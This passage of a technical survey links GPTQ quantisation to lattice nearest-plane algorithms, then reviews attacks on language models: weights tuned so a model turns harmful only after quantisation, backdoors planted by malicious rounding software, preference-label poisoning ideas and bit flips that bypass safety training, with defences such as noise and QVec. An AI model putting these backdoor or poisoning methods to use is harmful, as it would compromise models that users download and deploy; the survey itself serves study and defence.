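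Birnick proved that GPTQ and nearest plane always agree, as did Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) independently in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*. GPTQ normally runs from the first weight to the last, while nearest plane starts with the last basis vector, so GPTQ is nearest plane with the basis in reverse order and without basis reduction. GPTQ adjusts the weights and nearest plane adjusts the target, but Birnick shows that each GPTQ correction amounts to projecting the remaining target onto the space spanned by the remaining columns. This projection removes only a component perpendicular to all those columns, so it can't affect any later rounding.

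### The error bound and its conditions

The nearest plane algorithm's bound, half the diagonal of the Gram–Schmidt box, therefore also applies to GPTQ. In the example, the bound is 2.69 if GPTQ starts with the second weight and 3.81 if it starts with the first. Starting with the first weight gives (6, 0), which is no better than plain rounding.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues also show that the mean squared error is a third of its worst-case value if the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the box that nearest plane assigns to a lattice point.

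The bound requires linearly independent columns, evenly spaced levels and, most importantly, no clipping. Suppose the first weight is 7.4 instead of 6.4. GPTQ then computes 7.68 and would round it to 8, which doesn't fit in four bits. Using 7 instead leaves an error of 3.68, above the bound of 2.69. A larger step size would prevent clipping, but it would also lengthen the basis vectors and so raise the bound.

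Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues tested two ways to avoid clipping with small steps. One stores the few overflowing weights separately as floating-point numbers. The other allows any integer but gives common ones shorter codes. On the language model Qwen3-8B, the second method had the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared at a given average number of bits. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.)

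Even without clipping, the bound covers only one layer's outputs on the calibration data. It doesn't limit the error of the whole network, where quantising earlier layers changes the inputs to later ones. Birnick notes that nearest plane can allow for this by building the basis from the changed inputs while keeping the original outputs as the target.

Finding the order with the best bound is NP-hard. A common rule is to start with the weights whose inputs are largest, which gives the better order in the example. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues propose building the basis by always adding the vector with the shortest remaining Gram–Schmidt part. This tightens the bound further but improves accuracy only modestly.

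### Why GPTQ skips basis reduction

Basis reduction would find the closest lattice point in the example, (33, 13), which is 0.57 from the target. Its weights are (8, −1), but 8 is out of range. Clipping it to 7 raises the error to 5.91, which is worse than plain rounding. The textbook lattice algorithms conflict with the box constraint in the same way.

Basis reduction also takes a lot of computation. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues estimate that reducing a basis of n vectors takes on the order of n⁴ operations. The reduced basis depends on the quantisation step sizes, so the developer generally has to repeat the reduction for every neuron. GPTQ factorises one matrix in about n³ operations and uses it for the whole layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, basis reduction would take about 10¹⁸ operations and GPTQ about 10¹¹, ignoring constant factors.

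Reducing the error on the calibration data can also make the network worse on other inputs. In the example, (1, 4) has the smallest calibration error of any pair of 4-bit integers, 0.72. But for the new input (1, 0), the neuron outputs 6.4 with its original weights, 7 with GPTQ's weights and 1 with (1, 4). Birnick warns that basis reduction could cause this kind of overfitting and leaves testing it to future work. Real calibration sets contain many more than two inputs, which reduces the risk. Regularisation also helps. With μ = 1, the best pair in the example is (7, 0), which is GPTQ's answer.

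In practice, nearest plane without basis reduction recovers most of what plain rounding loses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *OJBKQ* that Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.13 on one test text before quantisation, 8.53 after plain rounding and 6.54 after GPTQ.

### Lessons for attacks with bounded integers

An attacker who flips labels could use the same method, keeping the original basis, rounding each coefficient to a permitted value and choosing the rounding order carefully. The attacker could first solve the relaxation in which each label can take any value from 0 to 1, then use nearest plane instead of random rounding to turn the fractions into flips. This suggestion is untested, since Yang and colleagues compared only the full lattice attack and greedy selection.

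If it skipped basis reduction, such an attack could also handle their test with 160,000 comparisons and 384 features, which was too large for the lattice attack. With the penalty coordinates in place, each nearest-plane decision can be made by updating a 384 × 384 matrix, so the run takes tens of billions of operations, which a graphics card can do in seconds.

Basis reduction may still help attackers, even though GPTQ succeeds without it. A developer has little reason to find the closest lattice point, because the residual on calibration data is only a proxy for the model's quality. In preference poisoning with log-linear models, the effect matrix is exact, so a smaller residual brings the attacker closer to the intended model. Limits on the permitted values also matter more for an attacker, because a label has only two values, both at a limit, while a 4-bit weight has 16 and often stays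 clear of both ends.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues test a compromise that respects the limits but searches more widely. Their method runs nearest plane once in the ordinary way, then several more times with random rounding that favours nearer integers, and keeps the result with the smallest residual. In the example, rounding the second weight to 1 instead of 0 leads to (5, 1), which reduces the error from 1.71 to 1.46. Rounding it to 4 would give the best permitted pair, (1, 4). The method gave lower perplexity than existing methods at 3 and 4 bits for a similar amount of computation. The thesis *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes the same extension of randomised nearest plane to general box-constrained problems. An attacker could use the method with any effect matrix, although the number of runs needed to find a much better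 answer may grow quickly with the number of labels.

### Models that turn harmful when quantised

Many weights round to the same integer. With a step size of 1, every weight between 5.5 and 6.5 becomes 6. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantises it. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this on image classifiers.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models. The attacker first trains a harmful model and finds the interval in which each weight keeps its quantised value. Further training then removes the harmful behaviour at full precision, using projected gradient descent to keep every weight inside its interval, so the quantised model is unchanged and still harmful.

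The attacked version of the code-writing model StarCoder 3B wrote secure code in 82.6% of tests at full precision but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantisation. Another attack made Gemma 2B mention McDonald's in up to 74.7% of its answers after quantisation, but almost never before it. Safety training didn't prevent this in Phi-3-mini, where the rate rose from 0.27% to 72.3%. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, so a user who checked only those scores, or tested only the full-precision model, would not have noticed either attack.

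This attack reverses the usual order of relaxing and rounding. The attacker first fixes the integers by ordinary training, then looks for real numbers that round to them. The second step is a continuous problem with a separate interval for each weight, so the attacker never has to search for a lattice point. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* uses a different training objective but the same projected gradient descent.

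The 2024 attack covers formats that round each weight separately, but not methods such as GPTQ, where the final integers also depend on the other weights and on calibration data that the attacker may not know. But complexity alone is not a reliable defence. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) attacks GGUF, a more complicated family of formats used by ollama and llama.cpp. Across nine formats and three models, the rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantised versions.

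One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising, which pushes some of them into neighbouring intervals. When Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this on Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after quantisation from 18.5% to 97.5% without harming the model. Ten times as much noise destroyed most of its programming ability.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) replaces random noise with a deliberate shift. Its defence, QVec, calculates how far quantisation moves each weight, moves the original weight a fraction α of that distance in the opposite direction, and quantises again. For example, quantisation moves 6.4 down by 0.4 to 6. With α = 0.3, QVec first raises the weight to 6.52, which rounds to 7. With evenly spaced levels, the defence therefore reverses the rounding of exactly the weights closest to a boundary.

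The table shows how often attacked models misbehaved after quantisation:

| Behaviour | Model and format | No defence | Noise | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a chosen phrase | Gemma 2B, 8-bit | 92.9% | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma 2B, 8-bit | 25.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests | Gemma 2B, FP4 | 60.7% | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Writes insecure code | StarCoder 1B, 8-bit | 97.3% | 51.6% | 23.0% |

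QVec usually did better than noise, but both can damage the model. In one 4-bit format, Gemma's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 38.9% to 31.9% with QVec and to 30.7% with noise. When examples of the attack are available, QVec's published procedure chooses α partly by measuring the attack's success. A real defender often has no such examples, so the defence may work less well in practice.

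### When the attacker controls the rounding

QVec doesn't protect users whose quantisation software is malicious. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack, called QuRA, in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. The user supplies a harmless model, and the software rounds each weight up or down so that a trigger in the input produces the attacker's chosen label.

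QuRA first fixes the rounding of some weights to strengthen the backdoor. In every layer but the last, it then chooses the remaining roundings to keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small on clean data, where W and Ŵ are the layer's weights before and after quantisation. This is GPTQ's objective with two options per weight, so it is a closest vector problem with a box constraint. In QuRA, a small residual hides the attack by preserving accuracy on normal inputs. The harm comes from the weights fixed earlier and from a classification loss in the last layer.

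QuRA uses gradient descent for this step, not a lattice algorithm. It relaxes each up-or-down choice to a number between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty that is largest at ½ and zero at both ends. After the descent, it rounds up the weights whose number is above ½.

At 4 bits, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on most of the image classifiers tested, and accuracy was at most 1.87 percentage points lower than after ordinary quantisation. The attack was generally weaker at 8 bits because the levels are closer together and changing the rounding direction has less effect.

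### Bit flips as binary programs

Attackers can also change the stored integers after deployment by flipping bits in memory. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) introduced a greedy method, progressive bit search, which uses gradients to rank bits and limits the total number of flips. According to *BitFlipScope* (2025), this method reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips.

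Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, replaced the greedy search with a binary integer program. Their attacker wants one particular image to get a wrong label while other images keep theirs. Every bit that may change is an unknown equal to 0 or 1, and the attacker has to

minimise L₁(b̂) + λ·L₂(b̂) subject to ‖b̂ − b‖² ≤ k.

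Here b and b̂ are the bits before and after the attack. L₁ is zero once the wrong label's score is high enough and the right label's is low enough. L₂ measures errors on other images. Because each bit is 0 or 1, ‖b̂ − b‖² is the number of flipped bits, so the constraint allows at most k flips.

They solve this with the box-and-sphere ADMM relaxation. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, the attack always succeeded, with 7.37 flips on average, and it reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09%. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) uses the same relaxation for a mixed-integer version in which the attacker also adjusts the input. That version needed 3.4 flips on average and succeeded 95.63% of the time. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) applies the relaxation to an attacker who can also influence the model's training.

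Bai, Wu and colleagues' problem is nearly a CVP. They change only last-layer weights, so each bit flip changes a label's score for a given image by a fixed amount, and the effects add exactly. The problem differs from a CVP in that it has no single target effect, since any score beyond the threshold is good enough, and L₂ is a classification loss instead of a distance.

Bit-flip attacks on language models mostly use gradient-based search. *TFL* (2026) cites one attack that severely damages several families of models by flipping a single bit, and another that bypasses safety training with fewer than 25 flips. An attacker who flips only one bit needs a good ranking of individual bits and can ignore how flips interact. An 8-bit model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion bits to rank, but about 2 × 10²¹ pairs of bits.

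An attacker does not always need to search the target model for bits to flip. Wang, Larson and colleagues found damaging bits in public language models, then flipped the same positions in models that add image inputs to those language models. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested.

One defence forces attackers to flip more bits for each useful change. *DeepNcode* (2024) stores every 4-bit weight as a 9-bit codeword, chosen so that values one flip apart in the ordinary format are far apart in the new one. It estimates that attackers would need about six times as many flips for 4-bit weights, and about eleven times as many for 8-bit weights with a similar code. The 4-bit weights then take more than twice the memory, which cancels much of the benefit of quantising.

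None of these attacks on weights solves the closest-vector form directly. QuRA contains a closest vector problem but relaxes it, and the others use projected gradient descent, ADMM or greedy search. Most lack the single target effect or the fixed effect matrix that this form requires.
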